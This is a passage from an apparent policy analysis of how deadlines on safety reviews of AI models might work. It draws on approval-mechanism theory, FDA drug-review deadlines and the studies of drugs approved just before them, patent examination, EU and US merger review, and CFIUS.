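So far, one decision-maker has borne all the costs. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) splits the decision between a company that pays for research and wants approval, and an evaluator that wants to approve only good products. Both see all the results. The company can abandon the product at any time, and the evaluator never approves one that it expects to do more harm than good.

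Suppose the evaluator gains 5 from approving a safe model and loses 95 from approving a flawed one. It breaks even on approval when the chance of a flaw is 5%. In the weekly example with the better tests, the chance falls to 3.8% after two clean weeks. If the developer controls the research, it will stop there and ask for approval, because more tests could only lose it an approval it can already get.

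An evaluator that can keep asking for more research will do so and set a high standard, because it gets the information without paying for the tests. But a high standard reduces the company's chance of approval and makes the company quicker to give up after a discouraging result. The evaluator does better by committing to a more lenient standard before research begins, which persuades the company to continue. Both sides prefer this to an open-ended demand for evidence.

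| Arrangement | Standard for approval | Harmful products approved | Good products abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company decides when to stop and asks for approval once | Lowest | Most | Fewest |
| The evaluator commits to a standard in advance | In between | In between | In between |
| The evaluator can always ask for more research | Highest | Fewest | Most |

Henry and Ottaviani compare these arrangements with a planner who follows Wald's method and counts everybody's gains and losses. If research is free and nobody minds waiting, a company that controls the research gets too many harmful products approved, while the other two arrangements lead to no mistakes. When research is expensive, companies abandon too many good products under all three. If research is expensive enough or delay is harmful enough, the evaluator's standard is also too strict, and letting the company decide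 when to stop is best.

For AI, testing is relatively cheap, which favors giving the evaluator more control, but a month of delay can be very expensive, which favors giving the developer more. The danger of abandoned research is probably smaller than for drugs, because a developer with a finished model has already paid for most of the work. Under a voluntary scheme, though, a developer that faces endless requests can leave the review and release the model anyway.

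OpenAI's blueprint would leave the reviewer weaker than any of these arrangements would, because CAISI couldn't refuse a release. A time limit also isn't the kind of commitment that helps in Henry and Ottaviani's model. Developers have a reason to produce evidence if they know what will satisfy the reviewer, but if they know only the deadline, they can wait for it to pass.

*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) shows that an evaluator can do better still by changing its standard during research. The best rule lowers the standard as research goes on, to keep the company from quitting after bad results. If the company has private information about its product, the evaluator may also offer a fast track, which starts with an easier standard that jumps when the track expires. This time limit is useful because the company doesn't get approval merely by waiting for it to end.

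### A limit with extensions

The table compares two fixed testing periods with the best length for each of four versions of the weekly example. Each figure is the average loss from delay plus the expected harm. Testing ends early if the reviewer finds a flaw.

| Situation | Two weeks | Five weeks | Best length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better tests | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 (five weeks) |
| Weaker tests | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.2 (eight weeks) |
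| Better tests, with harm of 1,000 | 37.0 | 10.1 | 5.2 (nine weeks) |
| Tests that can't find half of all flaws | 6.2 | 7.4 | 6.2 (two weeks) |

A fixed period of five weeks is close to the best choice in the first two cases. It does badly when the potential harm is much greater, and it wastes three weeks when the tests have a large blind spot. If five weeks is only a maximum, a reviewer who knows about the blind spot can stop early.

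A pure stopping rule would give the best length in every case if the reviewer used the right numbers, but the reviewer has its own reasons to ask for more time. If it gave delay only a tenth of the weight it should, it would test for nine weeks in the first case instead of five. The developer also can't know in advance when the review will end if the evidence is mixed, as in Wald's test.

A limit with extensions can keep some of this flexibility while setting a known date. The review would end after five weeks unless the reviewer explained in writing which test it wanted to run next, how likely the test was to find a flaw, and why the result would justify another week. With the better tests, the reviewer couldn't justify a sixth week, because that week would prevent harm of only 0.34 and cost 0.5. With the weaker tests, the reviewer could justify three more weeks. With the better tests and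 a harm of 1,000, it could justify four more. The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement for renewing final emergency orders.

Somebody else would have to check the reviewer's figures, or the reviewer could exaggerate them to get every extension it wanted. An auditor could plant known flaws in some models and count how many the reviewer's tests find in a week. The harm from a serious flaw is harder to measure, so a legislature might set that figure for each type of risk before anyone knows which developer's launch depends on it.

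## Review deadlines for new drugs and patents

In the examples above, the losses from a two-week limit depend on invented figures, but for new drugs, researchers can check what happened. The FDA has had time goals for its reviews since 1992, and many of the drugs it approved under them later received new safety warnings or left the market.

### Fees in exchange for dates

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of FDA complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about which drugs it rejected. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between FDA, Congress, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay fees, and FDA would use the money to hire reviewers and would aim to decide on applications within set periods.

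The original goals were 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, meaning one that has no satisfactory alternative or is a significant improvement on existing products. Congress shortened the standard period to ten months in 1997, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The ten-month and six-month goals still apply, but since the law's 2012 renewal, the period for a novel drug has started 60 days after submission, once FDA has checked that the application is complete enough to review. The company therefore waits about 12 months after submitting for a standard decision and eight for a priority one.

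FDA meets a goal by sending the company a complete answer, which can be an approval or a list of the problems that prevent one. If FDA misses the goal, the default is a hold: the drug stays off the market until FDA decides. The deadline binds only the reviewer. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that FDA promises to decide on time for 90% of new drugs, but that no law requires it to.

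The 90% target affects which reviews FDA has reason to hurry. If 30 applications are due in a year, FDA can be late on three and still meet the target. Once an application is late, further delay has no effect on whether FDA meets it. A manager who cared only about the target would move staff from late applications to those that can still finish on time.

FDA had good reason to care about the target. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff if it missed its goals. EPA risks much less under the chemicals law, because it only has to refund one manufacturer's fee.

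### Shorter reviews and a larger staff

FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by KFF Health News. The average can exceed FDA's goals for review time because each goal covers only one round. A company that receives a list of problems from FDA has to respond and wait through another round.

FDA's drug center also grew, from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The deadlines and the money came at the same time, so we can't tell from the fall in review times how much either achieved alone. With more reviewers, FDA might have cleared its backlog without any deadline. The drug program is therefore poor evidence that a deadline would speed up CAISI's reviews if Congress set one without funding more staff.

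Opponents of the fee law objected that it made FDA too dependent on the companies whose products it reviews. A private AI evaluator that relies on developers for its income has the same problem, and a developer can also switch to another evaluator, which a drug company cannot do with FDA.

### Approvals in the last month

Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs that FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely FDA was to approve a drug still waiting. After the six-month goal for priority drugs took effect, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the law that set this goal, approvals had been unusually rare in the sixth month.

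For standard drugs, the table gives the approval rate in three months of the review, relative to the baseline in the researchers' model.

| When the company applied | Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fee law | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Under the 12-month goal | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Under the 10-month goal | 7.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The peak in approvals moved from month 12 to month 10 when Congress moved the deadline. That shift would be hard to explain by anything about the drugs themselves, so the deadline almost certainly affected when FDA approved them. The drop after the deadline was less clear under the ten-month goal. The approval rate in month 11 was about half that in month 10, but the difference could be due to chance.

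FDA's reviewers could also meet the deadline without approving a drug they doubted, by sending the company a list of problems. This hands the work back to the company and usually carries less risk for FDA's reputation. In theory, this option should make reviewers less likely to lower their standards at the deadline, but approvals still piled up before it. Carpenter and colleagues couldn't see how often reviewers used the option, because FDA does not consistently release data on drugs it hasn't approved.

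### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first test of whether these last-minute approvals were worse. According to Harvard Magazine, they used approval times for all the new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient the FDA had not approved before) that the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the data in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the researchers published a correction and a reply.

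In the fuller 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. Their main sample contained 337 drugs from 1993 to 2007. They adjusted for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, the year of the application, the company's experience with FDA and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the standard errors they report.

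| What happened after approval | Last-minute drugs compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA required a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a label | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| The drug left the market for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| FDA or the company issued safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| The company discontinued a form of the drug, such as one dose of a tablet | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

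The interval for withdrawals is very wide because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons. The data are compatible with either a modest increase or a very large one, so the figure of 6.9 is only a rough estimate. The result for discontinued forms could be due to chance, and companies also discontinue products that sell poorly.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the new analysis too, objecting that it left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding variables they considered plausible, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time constraints and later safety problems.

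When events are rare, a few corrections to the data can greatly change the result. Suppose a sample has 11 withdrawals, eight among drugs approved just before their deadlines and three among an equally large group of other drugs. The drugs approved just before their deadlines then appear nearly three times as likely to be withdrawn. If corrected approval dates move two of the eight into the other group, the split becomes six to five and the difference almost disappears.

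*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), a later FDA study, also included 11 withdrawals. It used an internal FDA database that covered more than 200 drugs, 30 of which later received boxed warnings, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. How close an approval came to the goal date did not help predict boxed warnings or withdrawals. Drugs with priority review, or with a boxed warning from the start, were more likely to have serious problems later. The researchers concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid such problems with the data they currently receive.

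With only 11 withdrawals in the sample, finding that last-minute approval does not predict withdrawal is weak evidence that the deadline is harmless. Even if last-minute approval doubled the risk, an analysis of so few withdrawals could easily miss it.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues counted a wider range of problems. They followed all 222 novel drugs and biological products that FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. HealthDay reported a total of 123 safety events: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. Downing and colleagues found that products approved near the deadline had a rate of such events 1.9 times that of other products (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

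Their estimate is more precise because they had more events to compare, though a safety communication is usually less serious than a withdrawal. Together, the studies make a doubling of later problems more believable than a sevenfold increase, but they do not establish how much of the difference the deadline caused.

### Rushed reviewers or harder drugs

FDA staff said they had too little time to review and debate applications in a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees FDA. They worried most about the end of the process, when FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the drug's label. The inspector general found that deadlines encouraged a "rush to finalize drug labels".

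Doctors use a drug's label to learn who should not take it, at what dose it becomes dangerous and what it can't safely be combined with. A reviewer who is right to approve a drug could therefore still cause harm by leaving out a warning. A less hurried reviewer might have included some of the boxed warnings that FDA added later.

Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Among the drugs under the deadlines, last-minute drugs seemed less likely than others to have gone before a committee, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. The difference fits the explanation that FDA was short of time, although an agency also has less reason to consult outsiders about a drug that its staff find easy to judge.

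Time pressure could affect an AI review in the same way. If a reviewer and a developer agree early that a model can be released with safeguards, they may spend the last two days deciding which requests its filter should block and who should get access. They could get those terms wrong even if releasing the model was the right decision.

The other explanation for the safety record is that FDA approves the easy drugs early, so those still under review near the deadline are harder to judge. Suppose FDA reviews 100 drugs under a ten-month goal, and rushing has no effect on quality. Sixty are easy to judge, each with a 2% chance of a later safety problem, and FDA approves them by month eight. The other 40 are hard to judge, each with a 10% chance. FDA approves 25 of these in months nine and ten, and the remaining 15 later.

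| Approval | Drugs | Expected safety problems | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By month 8 | 60 | 1.2 | 2% |
| Months 9 and 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 10% |
| After month 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 10% |
| All drugs approved outside months 9 and 10 | 75 | 2.7 | 3.6% |

The last-minute drugs have nearly three times the problem rate of the rest, although the deadline harmed nobody. It would be more informative to compare drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved just after it. In this example, those two groups have the same problem rate. A higher rate among the last-minute drugs than the late ones would be much stronger evidence of rushing, since the late group should contain at least as many hard cases.

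Downing and colleagues found that products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events. This is consistent with reviewers finishing easy cases quickly, and suggests that a short review is not harmful if it ends because the reviewer is satisfied.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to address the problem by comparing last-minute drugs with drugs that FDA approved after a similar review time before the fee law, and the results supported their main finding. The comparison is imperfect because the average review before the law took almost three years, so a drug approved in its twelfth month had gone through unusually fast and may have been an easy case.

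Last-minute drugs might also differ from other drugs in ways unrelated to difficulty, such as the diseases they treat. To account for this, the researchers adjusted for disease and priority status, and also matched last-minute drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. Results varied somewhat with the method, but none of the methods showed significantly fewer problems among last-minute drugs. But matching works only for recorded characteristics, and the FDA's files contain no measure of how uneasy reviewers felt about a drug.

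### The December rush

A study of holidays and calendar dates avoids part of this problem, because a drug doesn't become harder to judge at the end of the year. For *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) collected thousands of approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Nearly 19% came in December, more than twice the share of an average month. American approvals were about 45% more frequent in the last ten days of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

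Formal review goals don't explain this pattern, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. Nor does FDA's budget year, which ends in September. The researchers think that regulators like to finish pending work before a natural break. In support, they found that only American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and that approvals in the Asian countries rose before the Lunar New Year while American and European ones did not.

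Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved that year for the same diseases. The estimate is more certain for Europe than for the United States, where it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. December approvals had even more reports in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in that month, which is consistent with reviewers being less careful when they had more work to finish.

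A popular drug collects more reports because more people take it. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the size of each drug's market in the United States and still found the difference. They also found that December drugs were no more novel than others in their chemistry or in how they act on the body. December drugs had not spent longer under review either, so agencies don't seem to have saved their hardest cases for the end of the year.

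The researchers tested whether companies had timed weak applications to reach a busy reviewer in December. They used application dates to work out when each American drug would have been due. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than others, which is evidence against strategic timing.

This result is also hard to reconcile with the view that December reviews are careless. If drugs due in December were usually approved in December, they should have shown more problems too. Both findings could hold if the due date poorly predicts the approval date, as it could when many reviews run late or take several rounds. Otherwise, something about the drugs that reviewers choose to finish in December may explain part of the 20%.

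Hurried reviewers could also finish on time by rejecting drugs, but Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why they approve them instead. Commissioners and journalists count approvals as a measure of productivity, while nobody can count the injuries that a rejection prevented. A company will protest a rejection at once, but a bad approval may go unnoticed for years. A government could create the same incentive to approve AI models by publishing how many its testers clear each year.

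### The benefits of faster approval

Delay also harms patients, because some die or get worse while a useful drug awaits approval. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that, under the fee law as a whole, patients gained more from earlier access than they lost from drugs that FDA later withdrew.

This doesn't contradict the studies of last-minute approvals, which compare drugs reviewed under the deadline system with each other, not with drugs reviewed before it. Suppose a drug prevents 100 deaths a year. If it reaches patients 14 months sooner, as the average drug did by 2001, it saves about 117 more people. Taking another month to check the label would lead to about eight more deaths. But if that month had a 5% chance of catching a mistake that would otherwise kill 200 people, it would prevent ten deaths on average and be worth the wait. A faster system can therefore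 be a large improvement even if it ends some reviews a month too early.

Estimates of the harm are much rougher than that example. Carpenter and colleagues calculated that each withdrawal for safety reasons was associated with about 30,000 additional reports of deaths and 160,000 of hospital stays. They called these figures only suggestive. Doctors and companies report an adverse event when they suspect a drug caused it, often without knowing that it did, and many events go unreported.

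Cohen and colleagues estimated the cost of the December rush in the United States and the European Union from four numbers:

- The agencies approve about 77 drugs in December each year.
- A drug approved at another time has about 1,200 reports of adverse effects.
- December drugs have 20% more.
- About 7.6% of reports concern a death.

Multiplying these gives roughly 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions give as many as 9,000. The calculation relies on the strong assumption that a careful review would have prevented every additional reported death. The researchers also acknowledge that if regulators are normally too cautious, a laxer review in December could do more good than harm. Even then, it would make little sense to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to come up before a holiday.

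Patient groups had campaigned for faster approval and had the most to gain from the deadlines, but some of their members came to regret the broader push for speed. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who lamented that the effort had helped to "unleash drugs with well-documented toxicities onto the market". For a patient with no other treatment, a risky drug may still be better than a long wait. Getting a slightly better AI model a month earlier is often less of a benefit, because customers can usually use an older model in the meantime.

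In Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008), Carpenter suggested that mechanisms "other than strict deadlines" might balance speed and rigor better, though he didn't want to abolish the deadlines. Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies for the seasonal rush. An agency could cap its approvals in any month at twice the average of the previous 11 months, or it could review drugs approved in late December again in January, before companies could sell them. Both remedies would delay some properly reviewed drugs, but the second review might also catch mistakes.

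An AI reviewer could use the second remedy only if the default is to hold the model's release, since customers might otherwise be using the model before the second review.

### More time for novel drugs and less for voucher holders

Since the 2012 renewal, FDA has had an extra 60 days at the start of a novel drug's review, on top of the ten-month or six-month goal. FDA also meets the company during the review, including once late in the process, to discuss problems it has found. A company that learns of a problem in month five has time to answer it before the goal date. In an AI review, a meeting halfway through a 30-day period could serve the same purpose if the reviewer had already run its most informative tests.

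In 2025, by contrast, FDA introduced national priority vouchers for a small group of products. The vouchers promise the companies that receive them a review in one to two months. This change is much larger than Congress's 1997 cut from 12 months to ten, so its effects may differ from those the earlier studies found.

The good safety record of short reviews in Downing and colleagues' sample may not carry over to voucher reviews. FDA was able to finish the reviews in that sample early, probably in part because the evidence was clear. A voucher goes to a product that serves a national priority, whether or not its application is easy to judge. If FDA gives a hard case two months, it has to add staff, check less or miss the promised date.

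It will take years to find out whether these reviews missed anything. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* found that, among products with a safety event, the median time from approval to the first one was 4.2 years, according to HealthDay. If that holds for voucher products approved at the end of 2025, about half of those that turn out to have a problem will not show it until 2030 or later. The quick approvals are therefore almost no evidence yet about the program's safety.

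The FDA can learn from a drug approved five years ago because doctors still prescribe it. By the time AI models had a similar record, developers would have replaced them many times. An AI reviewer would have to look for problems that appear within weeks, such as new jailbreaks or security incidents, and would learn less about harms that take longer to emerge.

Congress renews the fee law every five years, and the next renewal is due in 2027. FDA negotiates the new goals with the drug industry before Congress votes, so companies help decide how long reviews of their own products should take. AI executives had a similar influence on the American preview period, though they pay no fees toward the testing. A negotiated goal can be more realistic than one that legislators choose alone, but the patients who would suffer from a bad approval have less influence in the talks.

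### Patent examiners and their hours

Rushing is hard to separate from difficulty in the drug studies because reviewers influence how long each review takes. Patent examiners have less control over their time because the US Patent and Trademark Office allots them hours for each application, based on the technology and the examiner's seniority. The allotment falls when an examiner gets certain promotions, on the theory that experienced people work faster.

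In a 2017 article, the legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions to test how having less time affected their work. After their allotted time fell, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents appeared to be of below-average quality.

This design compares examiners with themselves, so differences between strict and lenient examiners can't alone explain the results. Examiners also gain experience gradually, while their allotted hours drop on a particular date, which helps separate the two effects. The comparison is still imperfect because a promotion can also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the examiner's work.

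A small cut in a patent examiner's hours can greatly reduce scrutiny. Suppose an examiner has 20 hours for an application and needs 12 of them to read it and write up the decision. That leaves eight hours to search for earlier inventions that would show the idea isn't new. If a promotion reduces the allotment to 16 hours, the total falls by a fifth, but the search time falls by half. AI evaluators under time pressure seem to do something similar when they run their standard tasks but cut back on elicitation and reading transcripts.

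Less searching leads to more patents because American law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the patent office can show a reason to refuse it. An examiner who runs out of time before finding an earlier invention has no such reason, so the application succeeds. A drug company, however, has to prove that its product is safe and effective, so an FDA reviewer who runs out of time can point to gaps in the evidence.

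The patent office has no release default in the strict sense, because an application doesn't automatically become a patent when the examiner's hours run out. But an AI reviewer that had to prove a model dangerous in order to stop it would be in much the same position as the examiner. With less time, it would find fewer dangers and clear more models, even if its standards stayed the same. If the developer instead had to show that the model was safe, a reviewer with less time might hold back more harmless models.

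Cohen and colleagues cite research that found spikes in patent approvals at certain times, similar to the spikes they found in drug approvals. Like FDA reviewers in December, patent examiners can run short of time at the end of a period even if they have a reasonable amount on average.

Unlike the limits in AI proposals, the allotments measure work rather than elapsed time. An AI reviewer with 12 testers and 20 working days could give one model 240 days of staff time. If three models arrived together, each could get only 80, although each would still have the full review period. To keep scrutiny steady, a legislature would have to fund a minimum number of staff days for each model as well as set a deadline.

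## Time limits in merger and foreign-investment review

Reviews of mergers and foreign investments often turn into negotiations over remedies, much as reviews of AI models turn into negotiations over mitigations. Merging companies can change their deal late in a review, for example by agreeing to sell a factory, whereas a drug company can't change a drug's chemistry in the last month of its review. The law sets time limits for merger and foreign-investment reviews, but companies and reviewers have both found lawful ways to get more time.

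The European Commission reviews large mergers that could reduce competition in the EU. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department share merger review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security.

| | EU merger review | US merger review | CFIUS |
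| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial stage | 25 working days | 30 days | 45 days |
| In-depth stage | 90 working days | 30 days, starting once the companies have supplied the requested documents | 45 days, plus 15 for the president if CFIUS refers the deal |
| If time runs out without a decision | The law treats the merger as cleared | The companies may merge unless a court stops them | The deal has no protection from a later order to undo it |
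| Main ways to gain time | Talks before filing, offers of remedies, stopping the clock | Document requests, timing agreements | Withdrawal and refiling, one 15-day extension |

### Automatic clearance in the European Union

Companies above certain sizes must notify the European Commission of a merger and may not complete it during the review. In Phase I, the initial stage, the Commission can approve the merger or, if it has serious doubts, open an in-depth investigation, called Phase II. The Commission settles more than 90% of cases in Phase I.

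Article 10 of the EU's merger law, *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (Council of the European Union, 2004), treats a merger as cleared if the Commission misses its deadline in either phase. This release default lets the merger go ahead, but in Phase I the Commission can avoid it by opening Phase II.

Automatic clearance is a more serious threat in Phase II because the European Commission must complete several steps before it can prohibit a merger. According to a flowchart in its *EU Competition Law Rules Applicable to Merger Control* (2014), it must put its objections in writing, let the companies see its file, hold a hearing if they ask for one, and consult a committee of member states. Unlike FDA, which can stop a drug trial with a phone call, the Commission can't do all this on the last day.

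The Commission gets more time when companies offer remedies. Phase I grows from 25 to 35 working days, and Phase II grows from 90 to 105 if the offer comes after day 55. An offer on day 60 therefore leaves the Commission 45 working days to check it, instead of 30. If an AI developer agreed to add a filter two days before a review deadline, a similar extension would give the reviewer time to test it. The companies can also request or accept up to 20 more days in Phase II.

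Article 10 also lets the Commission suspend the time limit if a company is responsible for a delay in supplying information. The Phase II maximum of 125 working days doesn't include these suspensions.

Much of the work happens before any of these periods begin. Companies have no duty to talk to the Commission before they file, but nearly all do, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers. These pre-notification talks reduce the risk that the Commission will reject the filing as incomplete or open Phase II. The Commission also wants the talks, because Phase I is the same length however complex the merger is, and starting early helps officials avoid running out of time.

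### A seven-week review after months of talks

In October 2025 the investment firm Carlyle signed a deal to buy BASF's coatings business. Carlyle already owned one of the world's two suppliers of polysulfide sealants for aircraft, a material BASF Coatings used. The Commission worried that after the merger, Carlyle could stop supplying BASF Coatings' rivals, which had no good alternative supplier.

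The companies notified the deal in April 2026, and the Commission cleared it within the 35 working days that apply when companies offer remedies. Carlyle agreed to sell its entire polysulfides business, including a plant in Germany, which completely removed the conflict of interest. The Commission also ran a market test, asking outside companies whether the remedy would work, and they responded positively.

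The limit made a simple remedy attractive. Carlyle could have promised to keep supplying rivals on fair terms, but the Commission would have needed to decide what counted as fair and who would monitor compliance. If Carlyle had offered too little and the Commission still had serious doubts on day 35, it would have had to open Phase II, which could have taken another 90 working days, or about four months.

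This is an inference from the timetable, because the public account doesn't include the offers Carlyle made or considered. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), part of a law firm's regular survey of merger reviews, attributes the speed to a well-defined remedy involving a single business. A full sale may have been the obvious answer with or without a deadline. The two sides probably did much of their bargaining before April. The case took about 7.8 months from announcement to decision, and the formal review was only seven weeks of that.

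### Timing agreements in American merger review

In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify both antitrust agencies. FTI Technology, which helps companies respond to the agencies, says the initial review takes 30 days. If an agency still has questions, it can issue a second request, a demand for further information that may require the companies to produce millions of documents.

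The companies must then wait until 30 days after they certify that they have substantially complied with the second request. They can take as long as they need to comply, so the request in effect pauses the waiting period until they answer it. After those 30 days, they may merge unless a court stops them.

Thirty days gives the agencies little time to read millions of documents, so they usually ask for a timing agreement, in which the companies promise to wait longer. The Justice Department's *Model Timing Agreement* (2018) describes these agreements as a "negotiated deviation" from the deadline that Congress set. Under the FTC's model, the companies promise not to merge for 60 to 90 days after they comply. The FTC calls this range a benchmark, not an upper limit. If the FTC sues, the companies also have to wait until five business days after a judge rules on a preliminary injunction.

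The legal waiting period still ends after 30 days. By default, the companies could then go ahead with the deal, but under the agreement they are contractually bound to wait.

Companies sign timing agreements because the agency controls the size of the second request. Jones Day's *US Antitrust Agencies Introduce Reforms* (2019) warned that an agency may be less willing to narrow its request or limit the number of depositions if the companies decline to sign. The FTC says that companies that restrict its staff's time may lose their chance to meet its leaders.

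Suppose a full second request takes six months to answer and a narrowed one takes four. Without an agreement, the companies wait six months plus 30 days, or about seven months. With an agreement, they wait four months plus 60 days, or about six months, so the whole review is shorter even though the agency has twice as long to decide.

Companies stop making this trade if the agency asks for too much. According to the law firm Morrison & Foerster, the negotiations had become so burdensome by 2026 that companies increasingly complied in full without an agreement, which left the agency just 30 days. In July 2026 the Justice Department responded with a new model agreement that lets companies start with the documents most likely to settle the case. The department offers them a meeting within 21 days of receiving the documents and tells them within another 14 days whether it will close the investigation,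 narrow its request or insist on full compliance.

Those 35 days begin only when the companies certify that the priority documents are complete, and the model sets no deadline for negotiating or producing those documents. If the department then insists on full compliance, the companies must finish answering the second request and wait another 60 days. Companies that paused work on the other documents would lose up to five weeks. Morrison & Foerster therefore advises companies to keep working on the full request in the meantime, even though this gives up part of the savings.

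### Withdrawing and filing again

CFIUS has 45 days to review a deal and may then investigate it for up to 45 more. In extraordinary circumstances it can extend the investigation once, by 15 days. If it can't resolve its concerns, it may refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

Filing is voluntary for most deals. Companies file because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", which means the government won't reopen the deal unless, for instance, they misled it or broke an agreement. Without clearance, a company can never be sure that a completed deal will stand. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that the committee's power to call in a deal never expires.

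Companies can also file a short declaration. CFIUS must respond within 30 days, but it may respond that it cannot reach a conclusion. Steptoe's *Insights From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* counts 11 such responses in 2025. CFIUS met its deadline in these cases, but the companies still had no safe harbor. A time limit on AI safety reviews would have the same weakness if reviewers could meet it by answering "inconclusive".

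When a full review is about to run out of time, the companies usually withdraw their filing with CFIUS's approval and refile, which starts a new review. Of the 207 full filings in 2025, companies withdrew 61 and refiled 51. In most of the 61 cases, CFIUS had told the companies that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider its proposed remedies. In seven cases, the companies abandoned the deal because no acceptable remedy existed or because they rejected the ones CFIUS proposed.

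CFIUS used its formal 15-day extension eight times that year, so refiling was more than six times as common. Congress capped the extension but not the number of times a company may refile. If a company withdraws on day 88, refiles ten days later and gets clearance on day 60 of the new review, it has waited 158 days, although neither review exceeded the 90-day limit.

Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the share of filings that companies withdrew and refiled at 18% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. Congress lengthened the review stage from 30 days to 45 in August 2018, but this did not produce a lasting fall in withdrawals. Companies withdrew 30% of filings during the investigation stage in 2017 and 13% in 2019, but the share was back to 26% in 2021 and 30% in 2022. These figures are only a partial test of whether a longer period reduces refiling, because they include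 abandoned deals and because some easy cases moved to the new declarations, which would raise the share among the remaining full filings.

CFIUS also tends to use all the time it has. Deals it cleared in the review stage took a median of 45 days, and those it cleared during an investigation took a median of 91. (A deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day.) These medians don't show whether CFIUS needed the full period or would have finished sooner under a shorter limit.

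They also leave out days when the government was shut down, because the law stops the clock when Congress fails to fund the committee's agencies. In 2025 and early 2026, the clock stopped for more than 120 days in total, and companies with a pending deal could do nothing to restart it. If an AI law allowed release once the deadline passed but didn't stop the clock during a shutdown, models could go on sale because nobody was at work to test them. If the law did stop the clock, a dispute over the federal budget could delay every model under review.

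### How much of the wait the limits cover

Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) and its 2026 update measure reviews from a deal's announcement to the reviewer's decision. They cover only what the firm calls significant investigations, so the averages below describe hard cases. The middle column converts working days into months.

| Reviews completed | Formal review period | Average time from announcement |
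| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Phase I with remedies, 2025 (nine cases) | At most 1.6 months | 11.9 months |
| EU Phase I with remedies, first half of 2026 (two cases) | At most 1.6 months | 7.8 months |
| EU Phase II, 2025 (two cases) | 7.1 months on average | 15.5 months |
| US investigations, 2025 (16 cases) | Two 30-day periods, without a timing agreement | 12.3 months |
| US investigations, first half of 2026 (nine cases) | Two 30-day periods, without a timing agreement | 9.9 months |

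In the nine EU cases from 2025 that ended in Phase I with remedies, the companies spent an average of ten months in pre-notification talks. Between 2011 and 2016, such cases took 7.3 months in total, under the same Phase I limit of 35 working days. The whole process therefore grew by more than four months despite the limit.

We don't know how long these reviews would take with no limit. The companies also use some of the uncounted time for work they would have to do anyway, such as collecting documents. But there is little sign that the statutory limits control total review time in hard cases. The American average fell by more than two months between 2025 and the first half of 2026, though the waiting periods didn't change. Dechert links part of the fall to the agencies clearing a backlog of older investigations.

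Time limits seem to work better in easy cases. Nearly 90% of the EU cases that ended in 2025 went through a simplified procedure, in which the talks before filing may be very short or skipped. A limit may help keep such reviews short, although a reviewer with no doubts has little reason to prolong them.

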